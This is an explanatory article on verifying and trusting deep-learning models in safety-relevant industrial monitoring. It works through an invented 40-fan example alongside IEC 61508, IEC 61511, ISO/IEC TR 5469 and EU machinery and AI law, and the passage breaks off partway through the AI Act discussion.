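# Trustworthiness, repeatability and verification of deep learning in safety-relevant industrial monitoring

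## What monitoring models do and what trusting them means

Industrial monitoring uses sensors or cameras to detect faults, defects or danger in machines, processes or products. Traditional monitoring follows fixed rules. An engineer decides how much vibration or heat is too much, and the equipment shuts down when a reading passes that level. Deep learning replaces the rule with a neural network, a mathematical function whose many adjustable values, called weights, come from example data rather than an engineer's specification. Where a missed fault could injure someone, the plant has to show that it can rely on the network, but it has no document setting out how the network should respond to each possible input.

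*Potential, Challenges and Future Directions for Deep Learning* (Fink, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that deep learning had made only limited progress with complex industrial machines, although their operators had long collected large amounts of sensor data. *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Lee, Su and colleagues, 2026) states that algorithms can handle inspection, quality control and maintenance tasks that used to depend heavily on manual work. These tasks differ in what the network outputs and in the consequences of a wrong output.

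### Five monitoring tasks

A worn bearing vibrates differently from a healthy one, so fault detection often starts with an accelerometer, which measures vibration. *Ball Mill Fault Prediction Based on Deep Convolutional Auto-Encoding Network* (2023) describes a system at Wuhan Iron & Steel Resources Group that monitors the bearings of a ball mill, a rotating drum that grinds ore. Every ten minutes, the accelerometer takes 1,024 readings a second for four seconds, and a neural network checks whether the recording matches healthy operation. Fink and colleagues distinguish detection, which determines only whether something is wrong, from diagnostics, which identifies the fault, and prognostics, which estimates how long the part will last.

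Park, Choo and Bae (2026), in *Factorized axis convolutional gated recurrent unit with dynamic adaptive pooling*, built a network for prognostics, using data from bearings that ran on test rigs until they failed. One of the rigs records 1.28 seconds of vibration (32,768 readings) once a minute. The value that the network should output at observation t is the fraction of life remaining:

r(t) = (T − t) / (T − 1)

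Here T is the observation at which the bearing failed, so r is 1 at the first observation and 0 at the last. Nobody knows T until the bearing has failed, so each complete training history requires running a bearing to failure, and the two public datasets contain only 15 and 17 bearings. The formula also makes r fall in a straight line from the start, whether or not any damage has begun. Fink and colleagues describe an alternative in which the system first detects the onset of a fault, such as a crack, and only then predicts how it will grow.

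A soft sensor estimates a quantity that no instrument measures reliably or in time. Sulfur recovery units, which clean acid gas at refineries, are a standard case. The hydrogen sulfide and sulfur dioxide in the tail gas often damage the analysers, which staff then have to remove for maintenance. *Approximated Orthogonal Projection Unit* (2024) uses a dataset from such a unit, with 10,080 records of five other measurements from which a model can infer the two concentrations. *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (2020) cites work from 2000 to 2007 that put neural-network soft sensors for this gas into industrial use. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) applies newer models to similar problems, including estimating the carbon dioxide left in a gas stream at an ammonia plant. Soft sensors are awkward for safety because the plant depends on the estimate most when the analyser is out of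 service and nobody can compare the two.

Visual inspection looks for defects in products. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes a Bosch system in series production that checks fuel-injector needles. Two cameras each take 18 pictures of a needle as it turns through a full circle. One network marks small defects near the sealing surface, and another checks whether the shaft is bent or misaligned. On 380 needles not used in training, the system found all 104 defective ones. When any single detection was enough to reject a needle, it also rejected 159 of the 276 good ones (57.6%). The engineers then added ten rules from the factory's existing acceptance standards, covering the size, position and number of marks. False rejections fell to 10.9% with no change to either network, which shows that much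 of a monitoring system's behaviour can depend on parts outside the network.

The fifth task is detecting people near machines. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, ran a soldering robot without fences on a motor production line. A laser scanner (LiDAR) scans the surroundings, and a network predicts which parts of the space are occupied. The robot stops if more than 0.1% of the inner zone is occupied, and slows to 70% of its normal speed if only the outer zone passes that level. Jayawickrama, Toikka and Ojala (2026), in *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR*, mounted a scanner on a crane, facing down. Within five metres, the best of their five detectors found about 85% of the people in the test scans. It therefore missed roughly one person in seven in a single scan, which is far too many for a worker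 to depend on the detector alone. "Missed detections dominate risk in our context," they write.

### An invented example: 40 fans

A hypothetical plant, whose numbers are all invented, has 40 identical industrial fans. A sensor on each fan makes one short vibration recording, called a window, every minute. A neural network computes a fault score from each window, and the fan stops if the score passes a set level. Each fan develops a bearing fault about once every five years, so the 40 fans together have about eight a year. If a bearing fails at full speed, the fan wheel can break up and throw fragments at people nearby.

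The stop exists to prevent injury, so it is a safety function. The standard IEC 61508 grades such functions by safety integrity level, according to how reliably they must work. The fleet produces 57,600 windows a day, or about 21 million a year, compared with eight faults.

### From training data to an alarm

*Digital support for visual inspections using deep learning*, an article from R. Stahl, a maker of explosion-protected equipment, explains how a network works. Each computing unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the units before it and passes the result on. During training, the network produces an output for an example with a known answer, a formula called the loss measures the error, and an algorithm shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. In the bearing-life network of Park and colleagues, the loss is the average squared difference between predicted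 and true remaining life.

The algorithm repeats this over the whole dataset many times. Krishnaraj and Chopade allow up to 50 passes for their defect-marking network. After each pass, they test it on images set aside from training. They stop when ten passes in a row bring no improvement, and they keep the best version. Machine-learning engineers call the set-aside images a validation set, but this has little to do with validating a safety system. Once training ends, the engineers can fix the weights. The result is a frozen model, whose parameters do not change while it is in use.

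A frozen model outputs a number, and someone has to decide which values count as an alarm. The Bosch system does not count detections with a confidence below 0.50, and the crane study used a threshold of 0.45. Neither threshold is a probability of harm, and a confidence of 0.9 does not mean that the network is right nine times in ten unless someone has checked.

Many monitoring networks produce no confidence at all, only a measure of how unusual the input is. Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction*, cut recordings from motors and other machines into windows of 100 milliseconds. Their network, trained on healthy data, reconstructs one sensor's signal from the other sensors. The score is the squared difference between the real signal x and the reconstruction x̂, and the alarm condition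 is

‖x − x̂‖² > μ + κσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of healthy scores and κ is a multiplier that the engineer picks.

With 57,600 windows a day, the number of false stops depends heavily on κ. If healthy scores on the fans followed a normal distribution, about one healthy window in 740 would exceed the threshold at κ = 3, causing about 78 false stops a day across the fleet. There would be about two a day at κ = 4 and about six a year at κ = 5. Real scores often have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so the true figures could be much higher. Raising κ also means that a real fault has to grow larger before the fan stops.

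Combining windows can also reduce false stops. The Bosch system rejects a shaft only if at least three pictures show it as bad. If the fans stopped only after three high windows in a row, κ = 3 would give about one false stop in 19 years, assuming independent windows. The real reduction would be smaller because windows are not independent: a disturbance to the sensor at 10:05 is probably still there at 10:06. The rule would also delay every genuine stop by two minutes.

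### Learning from faults or from healthy data only

The two main ways to train a fault detector are supervised classification and anomaly detection. In supervised classification, the network learns from labelled examples of each condition, such as "healthy" or "dry chain", and assigns new data to one of these classes. It can identify the type of fault, but it has no class for faults missing from its training data and may classify them as "healthy". In anomaly detection, the model trains only on healthy data and scores new data by their distance from the training data. It can respond to a fault that nobody anticipated, but it can respond just as strongly to a healthy machine operating in a new way.

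Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Multimodal Industrial Fault Analysis*, tested both anomaly detection and classification on one chain conveyor in a laboratory. They deliberately caused four faults (a misaligned guide rail, a dry chain, a loose chain and a foreign object in the chain) and collected 6,669 five-second clips of sound and vibration. An existing audio network turned each clip into a list of numbers, which let them measure the distance between clips. They used a clip's distance from the nearest healthy training clip as its anomaly score, and classified it by a vote over the labels of the 11 nearest labelled clips.

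An audio network named ECHO classified vibration data correctly 71.5% of the time. In anomaly detection with the same sensors, it scored 0.201 on a scale where 1 means that every faulty clip ranks above every healthy one and 0.5 is guessing. The two figures measure different things on different test clips, so they can't be compared directly. The test design may explain why the anomaly detection score was so far below guessing. All the healthy test clips came from a conveyor speed that was missing from the training data, while the faulty clips came from every speed at which the team had recorded faults. The new speed probably made the healthy clips differ more from the training examples than the faulty clips did. Anomaly detection worked much better with sound data, for which the best audio network scored 0.954.

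Jensen and colleagues found the same problem with load. When they left one load out of training, the scores of healthy machines at that load shifted, and a single threshold for all loads became impractical. They therefore keep a separate threshold for each operating condition and update it from windows whose scores are low enough to pass as healthy. This requires the system to know which condition the machine is in. It is also risky for bearings in particular, because a fault that grows slowly enough could pass as healthy and raise the threshold.

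Training on faults instead is often impractical because there are rarely enough examples. Jensen and colleagues point out that industrial machines are built to be reliable, and that wear can take months or years to become an observable fault. Even in factories where defects occur regularly, some kinds are much rarer than others. The Bosch training set, for example, has 1,099 pictures of delamination and 27 of one type of grinding defect. *Grounded Well-Condition Anomaly Detection on the Volve Field* (2026) notes that most public fault datasets get around the shortage by staging faults on a test rig. That paper uses real operating history from an offshore field, which has no fault labels. The fan plant would be in a similar position. After a year it would have millions of healthy windows and eight faults, perhaps none of the type that throws fragments.

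### What there is to trust

Lee and colleagues list several reasons why manufacturers hesitate to use these models: the data are noisy and incomplete, engineers cannot follow how the networks work, and the models perform poorly on machines or in factories other than the one that supplied the training data. The question "Is the network trustworthy?" is too vague to settle these concerns. Dividing it into claims that someone can check makes it manageable, and a few terms help distinguish those claims.

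Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements. If the requirement is that a fan stops within ten seconds of an alarm, an engineer can trigger alarms and time the stops. Validation checks that the system, and the requirements themselves, serve the intended use in real conditions. The system could pass the ten-second test every time and still fail validation if some bearings go from the first detectable sign of damage to breaking up in the minute between two windows.

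Repeatability means getting the same result when repeating a measurement or computation under the same conditions. For example, a repeatable model gives the same score each time it processes the same stored window on the same computer. Reproducibility means getting the same result under different conditions, such as on other hardware, at another site or after a new training run.

A missed detection is a real fault that the model classifies as healthy, and a false alarm is a healthy state that it classifies as a fault. The rates of both depend on whether one counts windows or fault episodes. A bearing fault that takes a week to develop yields about 10,000 windows, but it is one episode, and an alarm in any of those windows protects the fan if it comes in time. The two ways of counting can give very different results. In the Bosch test, the defect-marking network found only 37% of the human-marked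 defects in single pictures, but the complete system, which used 36 pictures per needle, caught every defective needle.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. On the fans, new grease, a replacement sensor or a speed outside the operating domain could cause it. The operating domain is the stated range of machines and conditions in which the model is meant to work. In the crane study, for example, detectors trained on road traffic found far more people after the researchers retrained them on scans from the site.

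Evidence that supports one claim about a system may not support another. The robot built by Kim and colleagues completed 322 of 324 soldering operations correctly, but this does not show whether it would stop for a worker's hand. The team makes this distinction, describing the person-detecting part as a research prototype rather than a certified safety system. R. Stahl is similarly careful about a camera system that checks the assembly of explosion-protected lamps. Assembly errors fell by 42% in trials, but the camera can check only what is visible, so the company recommends using it to support staff, not to replace full quality assurance.

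For the fans, one claim might be that the network stops the fan in time in at least 99 of 100 fault episodes, on these 40 machines and within a stated range of speeds. Another might be that it causes no more than one false stop per fan per year, which allows one false alarm in about 526,000 windows. A third could be that a stored window gives the same decision on every controller in the plant. An engineer can test the claim about controllers in an afternoon and the claim about false stops in about a year of normal running. The claim about stopping in time is the one that concerns people's safety, but at eight faults a year the fleet would take more than twelve years to produce 100 episodes.

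## Why the usual verification methods do not fit learned models

Engineers judge conventional safety software mainly by how people specified, wrote, reviewed and tested it, rather than waiting twelve years for enough failures before they accept it. Most of those steps depend on a specification, written in advance, of what the software should do. Nobody writes one for a neural network, so the same steps produce much weaker evidence.

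### How engineers verify conventional software

Suppose the fan plant used a fixed rule instead of a network: stop the fan within ten seconds if vibration exceeds 7 millimetres per second in three consecutive readings. Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers such software. The standard's third edition is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page. The draft of the new Part 3, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), starts with a specification of the safety requirements, followed by design, code, tests of single modules, tests of the assembled software and validation.

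Engineers check each stage against the one before. A reviewer can trace the words "three consecutive readings" in the fan rule to a counter in the design, and from there to the lines of code that increase and reset it. A test can then feed in two high readings followed by a normal one and check that the fan keeps running.

The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, lists the evidence needed for each requirement of the standard. Assessors must be independent of the software's developers. One independent person is enough at SIL 1, while SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. The guide also reproduces an informal scale of rigour from the standard. The lowest level, R1, covers field trials and tests based on judgement, with few or no objective criteria for passing. R2 adds objective criteria, such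 as a measure of how much the tests cover, and R3 requires systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof. The recommended minimum is R1 for SIL 1 and 2, R2 for SIL 3 where available, and the highest available level for SIL 4.

Test coverage usually means the share of the code that the tests run. Parasoft, which sells software-testing tools, reproduces the standard's recommendations. At all four levels, the standard highly recommends tests that enter every function. It also highly recommends tests that run every statement from SIL 2 up and tests that take every branch from SIL 3 up. At SIL 4 it adds MC/DC, a criterion that, as NASA explains, tests every decision in the code and the individual conditions that make it up.

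### "Recognise a failing bearing" is not a complete requirement

A complete specification for the fan network would state, for every possible vibration recording, whether the fan should stop. Engineers who could write one could program it directly and would not need a network. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, call it a paradox that machine learning is most useful where an exact specification is impossible. Their system stops a robot arm when a camera image shows a person nearby, and nobody can define a person in terms of pixels. They consider a complete specification at the start infeasible, so they revise the requirements, data and model in repeated cycles.

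The plant can still set a precise target, such as stopping the fan in time in 99 of 100 fault episodes. This target specifies how often the network must be right, but not which recordings come from failing bearings. If the network classifies a recording as healthy, a tester cannot look up the correct answer in the requirements, and someone may have to open the bearing to find it.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), identical to the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, lists the lack of a prior specification among the problems of verifying AI. The problem is less severe where a known scientific relationship links a model's inputs to its output. In such cases, according to the report, it is possible to show that the model meets safety requirements. A soft sensor for a well-understood chemical reaction might qualify.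 Bearing vibration is a harder case because it depends on the load, the mounting and the type of damage.

### Tracing and reviewing the weights

Deleting the counter from the fan rule makes one identifiable requirement fail, but a network's weights do not correspond to individual requirements. Each weight can affect the score of almost any window, and a reviewer cannot tell from reading a weight of 0.0137 whether it should be 0.0142. *Engineering Reliable Deep Learning Systems* (Santhanam, Farchi and Pankratius, 2019) describes this problem in terms of bugs. A bug is a deviation from expected behaviour, so without a statement of that behaviour there is "no simple definition of a bug".

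This also affects repairs. When engineers correct the counter in the fan rule, they can work out which other functions use it and repeat only the tests for those. When they retrain a network to recognise one more type of fault, its response to every other type may change, so they have to repeat all the tests.

Code review remains useful for the software around the network. The code that reads the sensor, compares the score with the threshold and cuts the power is ordinary software, and so are the ten acceptance rules in the Bosch needle inspection system. Engineers can specify, trace and test these parts in the usual way.

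### Running every line of code

The code that computes a network's output is short and repeats the same few operations for every unit, so processing a single window can execute nearly all of it. A test using one recording of a healthy fan could therefore reach 100% statement coverage of the fan network's code without including any faults.

A network's weights determine most of its behaviour. In many networks, each unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, much like a branch in a program. A program with ten yes-or-no branches has at most 1,024 combinations of outcomes, while a network with 1,000 such units could have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

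*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) reviews several coverage measures designed for neural networks. The simplest, neuron coverage, counts how many units the tests activate. It is a weak criterion because two tests could, in principle, switch every unit both on and off while leaving almost all combinations of unit states untried.

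### Small changes in the input

Since nobody can test every input, testers of conventional software divide the inputs into groups that the program treats alike, then test a few from each group and concentrate on the boundaries. For the fan rule, readings of 3 and 6 belong to the same group, and the most useful values to test are just below and just above 7. Testers of a network do not know where the boundaries are. Huang and colleagues describe how changes too small for a person to notice can change how a network classifies an image.

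A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 1,000 readings, s = Σ wᵢxᵢ, and every weight is either 0.5 or −0.5. If each reading shifts by 0.002 in the direction that raises the score, the total shift is

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.002 = 1

This is 500 times the change in any single reading. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically shifts the score by only about 0.03, so ordinary sensor noise is much less likely to flip the output than a change calculated to do so. A loose sensor or a new cable is more worrying than noise because it can alter all the readings in a consistent way.

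Engineers can write requirements about small changes to a model's input. Kurzidem and colleagues give the example that noise below a stated size may add no more than 0.01% new errors. Testers can check this by adding noise to stored images, and a mathematical proof can sometimes settle it for particular inputs. Such a requirement covers only the kinds of change that engineers thought to define.

### Training data as an unreviewed specification

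A network's training examples serve as its specification. Santhanam and colleagues wrote in 2019 that "data is the new specification", and Kurzidem and colleagues made the same point in 2026.

Reviewing such a specification is very difficult. At five seconds per window, one engineer would need about 15 years of full-time work to review one year of fan data, and would still not know which patterns the network had picked up. Kurzidem and colleagues warn that if all the good examples in a dataset come from bright daytime scenes and all the bad ones from the night, a network could learn to respond to the lighting. Similarly, if most of the faulty bearings in the fan data failed in winter, the network might learn to recognise cold grease.

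Gaps in the data also affect how the model behaves. People in most public image datasets are standing or walking, and Kurzidem and colleagues found that their detector had trouble recognising a person bending down to tie a shoe. Nobody decided that the robot arm could ignore people in that position. A reviewer might have noticed a rule in a written specification that applied only to upright people.

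The labels can be wrong too. *Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification* reports that people find only 50–80% of defective machined products by eye, and warns that these mistakes matter for models trained on the results. If a batch contains 50 defective parts, inspectors with that success rate would label 10 to 25 of them as good. A network trained on those labels would be trained to accept those defects. If the same inspectors labelled the test data, the test would also count accepting such defects as correct.

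Engineers can write down part of this specification by describing the operating domain. Kurzidem and colleagues list its elements with limits and assumptions, such as that people walk at up to 1.6 metres per second and move their arms and legs at up to 2 metres per second. A safety engineer can review that list and check whether the data cover it. The list determines which situations belong in the data, but the correct output for each image still depends on the labels.

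### Random failures and systematic faults

IEC 61508 classifies failures by cause. A random hardware failure, according to the definition quoted in Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification*, occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware, such as a relay wearing out. The other kind is systematic failure, which Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, defines as "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" (*systematic failure*, 2014). Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or something similar can remove that cause. Examples of systematic failures include programming errors and a valve installed backwards. These failures recur whenever the same conditions arise, but a proper correction should end them permanently.

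Engineers estimate the rates of random failures and use these rates to calculate how likely a safety function is to fail. According to exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, the standards committee left systematic failures out of that calculation because it thought a design change could fix them permanently. Engineers guard against systematic failures through careful work, including the tracing, reviews and tests described above.

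A frozen network's errors fit the definition of systematic failure, because a network that misclassifies a stored window once will do so every time under the same conditions. In practice, though, these errors differ from programming errors, which developers can find, correct and expect not to return. A network goes into service with many errors that its developers know only as a percentage, and retraining to remove one may introduce others.

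Kaiser, Griessl and colleagues (2022), in *VEDLIoT*, concluded that software with deep learning no longer has only systematic faults, because deep learning is probabilistic. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, offers a more precise account, in which the network is deterministic and the randomness comes from its inputs. The probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ e(x) P(x)

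where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, P(x) is the probability that x occurs in use, and e(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right.

Suppose that 90% of the fans' bearing faults begin in the outer ring and 10% in the cage, which holds the balls apart. If the network detects every outer-ring fault and no cage faults, its probability of failure is 10%, although it contains no randomness. At another plant, where 30% of faults begin in the cage, the same frozen network would have a failure probability of 30%. A network's failure rate therefore depends on the conditions of use and may not hold elsewhere.

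Safety engineers often use a fault tree, a diagram that shows how component failures combine into a dangerous event. These trees conventionally leave out software errors, but Pai includes a neural network's errors in the tree for a system that warns pilots of no-entry signs during taxiing. The system examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. For the system to miss fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, the network can miss the sign in at most 12.4% of individual images, and Pai sets the requirement at 10%. The calculation assumes that the images are independent. Pai acknowledges that successive video images are not, and argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting the requirement but not for verifying that the network meets it.

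Kurzidem and colleagues' detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 people (about 25%) in a deliberately difficult set of test images. Their target was fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. They calculated that combining nine consecutive images would meet this target, since 0.2518⁹ is about 0.000004, but only if the errors were independent. A worker who crouches to tie a shoe looks much the same in all nine images, so the detector may well miss the worker in every one. The calculation also compares a probability per group of nine images with a rate per hour, and the two are equivalent only if there is one opportunity for a dangerous miss each hour.

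*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) rejects measuring software safety through random failures, arguing that this is technically infeasible and does little to uncover the design problems behind the failures. The infeasibility argument is less convincing for networks, because engineers can sample inputs and count the errors, although confirming a very low failure rate takes a great many tests. The argument about design problems is stronger, because a measured failure rate of 10% on the fans would not reveal that the network misses every cage fault.

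Systematic errors also affect many machines at once. A broken vibration sensor leaves one fan unprotected, but a network that cannot recognise cage faults leaves all 40 fans unprotected against them, and a second copy of the network on each fan would miss the same faults. Lundteigen and Rausand describe this as a common-cause failure, in which one fault causes several supposedly separate channels to fail.

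### Comparison with sensors and human inspectors

Plants already depend on sensors and people whose internal workings nobody has verified step by step. A manufacturer tests an accelerometer by shaking it at known levels and comparing its readings with those levels, and a factory can test an inspector with parts that have known defects. It may seem unfair to require more than this kind of test for a neural network.

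The comparison with sensors has limits. If an accelerometer reads correctly at 5 and 10 millimetres per second, its physics gives good reason to expect a correct reading at 7. When a network gives correct answers on two recordings, that is much weaker evidence that it will be correct on a third that lies between them.

Human inspectors are a closer match, because they also learn from examples and cannot fully explain what they look for, but their measured error rates are high. Judi See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* describes an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in which 82 inspectors checked 140 parts used in nuclear weapons. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, compared with an industry average of 80%, and 35% of the good ones. See's earlier presentation, *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014), reviewed research since the 1950s and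 found that error rates of 20% to 30% were common. No defect was found by every inspector, and detection varied over time. A frozen network is at least consistent, and the Bosch system wrongly rejected only 10.9% of good needles, although the parts and defects were different.

These figures show that a complete specification cannot be a condition for every inspection task, since human inspectors would fail it too. But they do not justify using a network as a plant's only protection. Factories often add further checks to human inspection. *Science-Based Risk Assessment for the Categorization of Visual Inspection Defects* describes how makers of injectable drugs inspect every container and then often check a statistical sample of those that passed. Inspectors also differ from one another, whereas all copies of a network have the same blind spots. Still, extra human checks do not always help.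 For example, See found that a second inspection, guided by how confident the first inspector was, did not effectively improve accuracy.

Matching a human inspector would also be too low a standard for the fans. A system that detected 85% of faults would miss one about every ten months, 15 times as often as the claim of 99 in 100 allows.

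## Deciding how much safety rests on the model and which rules apply

The example target, that the fan network stops the fan in 99 of 100 fault episodes, was arbitrary. A real plant would base its target on the harm a missed fault could cause and on the other safeguards protecting people. The same analysis largely determines which legal requirements apply, because EU law treats a network that protects people differently from one that only improves quality or efficiency.

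### Listing the hazards

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the international report on AI and functional safety that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and risk as the combination of that harm's probability and severity. Engineers assess risk for both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

The main hazard on the fans is a wheel breaking up, and the network contributes to it by missing a bearing fault or detecting it too late. False alarms can also be dangerous. If a fan removes solvent vapour from a paint shop, an unnecessary stop could let flammable vapour build up. Frequent false stops can also lead to misuse, such as bypassing the stop or raising the threshold until the alarms cease.

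The network may also produce no output, for example after a cable breaks or a controller crashes. If the fan stops only when an alarm arrives, losing the output has the same effect as missing a fault. Engineers can reverse the logic so that the fan runs only while it keeps receiving fresh healthy results, and stops after three minutes without one. A broken cable then causes an unnecessary stop. That is better than a missed fault for most fans, but not for the one in the paint shop, where it might be safer to start a standby fan and stop the spraying.

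IEC 61508 ranks safe design first among the ways of reducing risk, followed by guards and protective devices, then information for users. The automatic stop is a protective device, and TR 5469 covers AI only at this second step. For the fans, safe design might mean a slower wheel or a walkway further away. Another option is a steel casing, which is much easier to test than a neural network. If the design changes ruled out injury, or if the casing could hold every fragment, a missed fault would be only a maintenance cost and the network would need no safety target.

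### Adviser, protective layer or sole protection

The plant has to decide how much to depend on the network to control the remaining risk. If the network is only advisory, it alerts a technician, who decides whether to stop the fan, while a separate trip (an automatic shutdown with a fixed vibration limit) protects people independently of the network. If the network is one of several protective layers, it stops the fan itself, but the trip or a locked enclosure would still prevent most injuries if the network missed a fault. If the network is the only safety function, there is no such backup, and a missed fault can lead directly to the fan breaking up at full speed.

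The model's role depends on how the plant operates, whatever the project documents call it. Suppose a plant stops measuring each fan's vibration by hand every month because the advisory network seems reliable. The network is then the only protection against any fault that the fixed trip cannot detect, even though its software has not changed.

### A failure target for the fans

In IEC 61508's terms, each bearing fault is a demand on the safety function, so one fault per fan every five years means 0.2 demands a year. Suppose the plant tolerates 0.001 dangerous failures per fan per year, where a dangerous failure is a fault that the system does not stop in time. The permitted probability of failure on demand is

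0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005

The system may therefore fail in at most one fault episode in 200. The earlier claim of 99 in 100 would allow 0.002 dangerous failures per fan per year, twice the tolerated rate.

IEC 61508 sets the following bands for safety functions demanded no more than once a year. The last column applies them to the fan fleet, which has eight faults a year.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Average time between missed faults, 40 fans |
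|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.25 to 12.5 years |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 12.5 to 125 years |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 125 to 1,250 years |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1,250 to 12,500 years |

The target of 0.005 lies in the SIL 2 band and corresponds to one dangerous failure in 25 years across the fleet. For functions used more often, such as stopping a robot whenever a person approaches, IEC 61508 uses dangerous failures per hour instead. SIL 2 for these functions means between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million hours.

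The tolerated rate of 0.001 is a judgement. TR 5469 describes tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current state of the art. The fan figure also counts break-ups rather than injuries. If someone is within range 10% of the time, and every break-up at those times causes an injury, the fleet would injure someone about once in 250 years. But plants should be careful about reducing the estimate this way, because a technician may walk up to a fan that sounds wrong, so people are more likely to be nearby when a bearing is failing.

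The 0.005 covers the whole safety function. If the sensor, the controller and the switch that cuts the power together account for 0.001, that leaves 0.004 for the network. This allowance has to cover both late and missed alarms.

To be a SIL 2 function, the stop would have to meet the numerical target, and its hardware design and software development would also have to satisfy IEC 61508.

### What IEC 61511 allows a plant to claim

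The applicable standard depends on the industry. *AI at work* (2021) describes IEC 61508 as the basic standard, with IEC 62061 and ISO 13849 for machine controls and IEC 61511 for the process industry, which includes chemical plants and refineries.

Under IEC 61511, a plant can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for a protective layer in its ordinary control system, unless it builds that layer to the standard's requirements for safety equipment. A neural network monitoring a fan from ordinary plant computers would therefore count as failing on one demand in ten, even if it had missed only one fault in 200 during testing.

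With that limit, each fan would have 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 dangerous failures per year. This is 20 times the tolerated rate, so other protective layers would have to supply the remaining reduction. The limit applies even to a network with good test results because it also allows for problems that the tests may not reveal, such as an engineer changing the control software without a safety review.

IEC 61511 also lets plants use a device's record in similar service as evidence that it is suitable. This helps much less with a neural network than with a sensor that plants have used for years, because every retraining produces a new version with no record of its own.

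### Technology classes and usage levels

According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text of TR 5469, established functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it. TR 5469 classifies AI in safety systems by what the AI does (its usage level) and how far engineers can show that it has the properties safety requires (its technology class). The last column of this table gives examples of the levels for the fan plant.

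| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible use at the fan plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions possible | The network stops a fan by itself |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | The network checks the health of the trip's sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | An AI tool helps to design the trip's logic |
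| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot make automated decisions | An AI tool helps to design a vibration display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with a possible indirect effect on it | The network advises on bearing replacement |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A separate model forecasts electricity use |

Level C includes AI that changes how often the safety system has to act. If the advisory network led technicians to replace three-quarters of failing bearings early, demand on the fixed trip would fall from 0.2 to 0.05 a year, and the trip's permitted failure probability would rise from 0.005 (SIL 2) to 0.02 (the less strict SIL 1). But TR 5469 reserves level C for AI whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. A plant that used the lower demand rate to justify a cheaper trip would be depending on the network for safety,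 so the network would no longer qualify for level C.

Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. For Class II technology, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify further requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For Class III technology, no known methods achieve it. One system can contain components from several classes. The software libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

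The difference between Class II and Class III matters most for the fans. The choice between them depends on whether the team can find suitable additional methods and show that they work, so it can't be made from the type of network alone. A team that puts its model in Class II at the start of a project therefore assumes much of what the project has to prove.

TR 5469 permits learning during use only at level D, and a draft EU rule on AI in medicine manufacturing is similarly strict for critical uses. This favours a frozen model for the fan stop.

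TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance and sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts. Part 1 contains requirements for engineers to use alongside the existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. Part 2 contains guidance, according to *New Work Item Proposal* from the British standards body BSI, and part 3 contains examples. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series, according to BSI. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia lists part 3 as a committee draft, an early stage at which national bodies comment on the text. Comments closed on 11 April 2026.

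### EU law on AI in machinery

Two EU laws matter most for the fans. The Machinery Regulation (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) sets health and safety requirements for machines and applies from 20 January 2027 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). The AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Union, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, 2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changes how the two laws interact.

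Under the AI Act, AI in a product is high-risk if it is either a safety component of the product or the product itself, and if certain EU laws cover the product and require an independent organisation to assess it.

The 2026 amendment redefines "safety component" to cover any component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure endangers them. AI that serves only non-safety aspects of quality control, convenience or performance optimisation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

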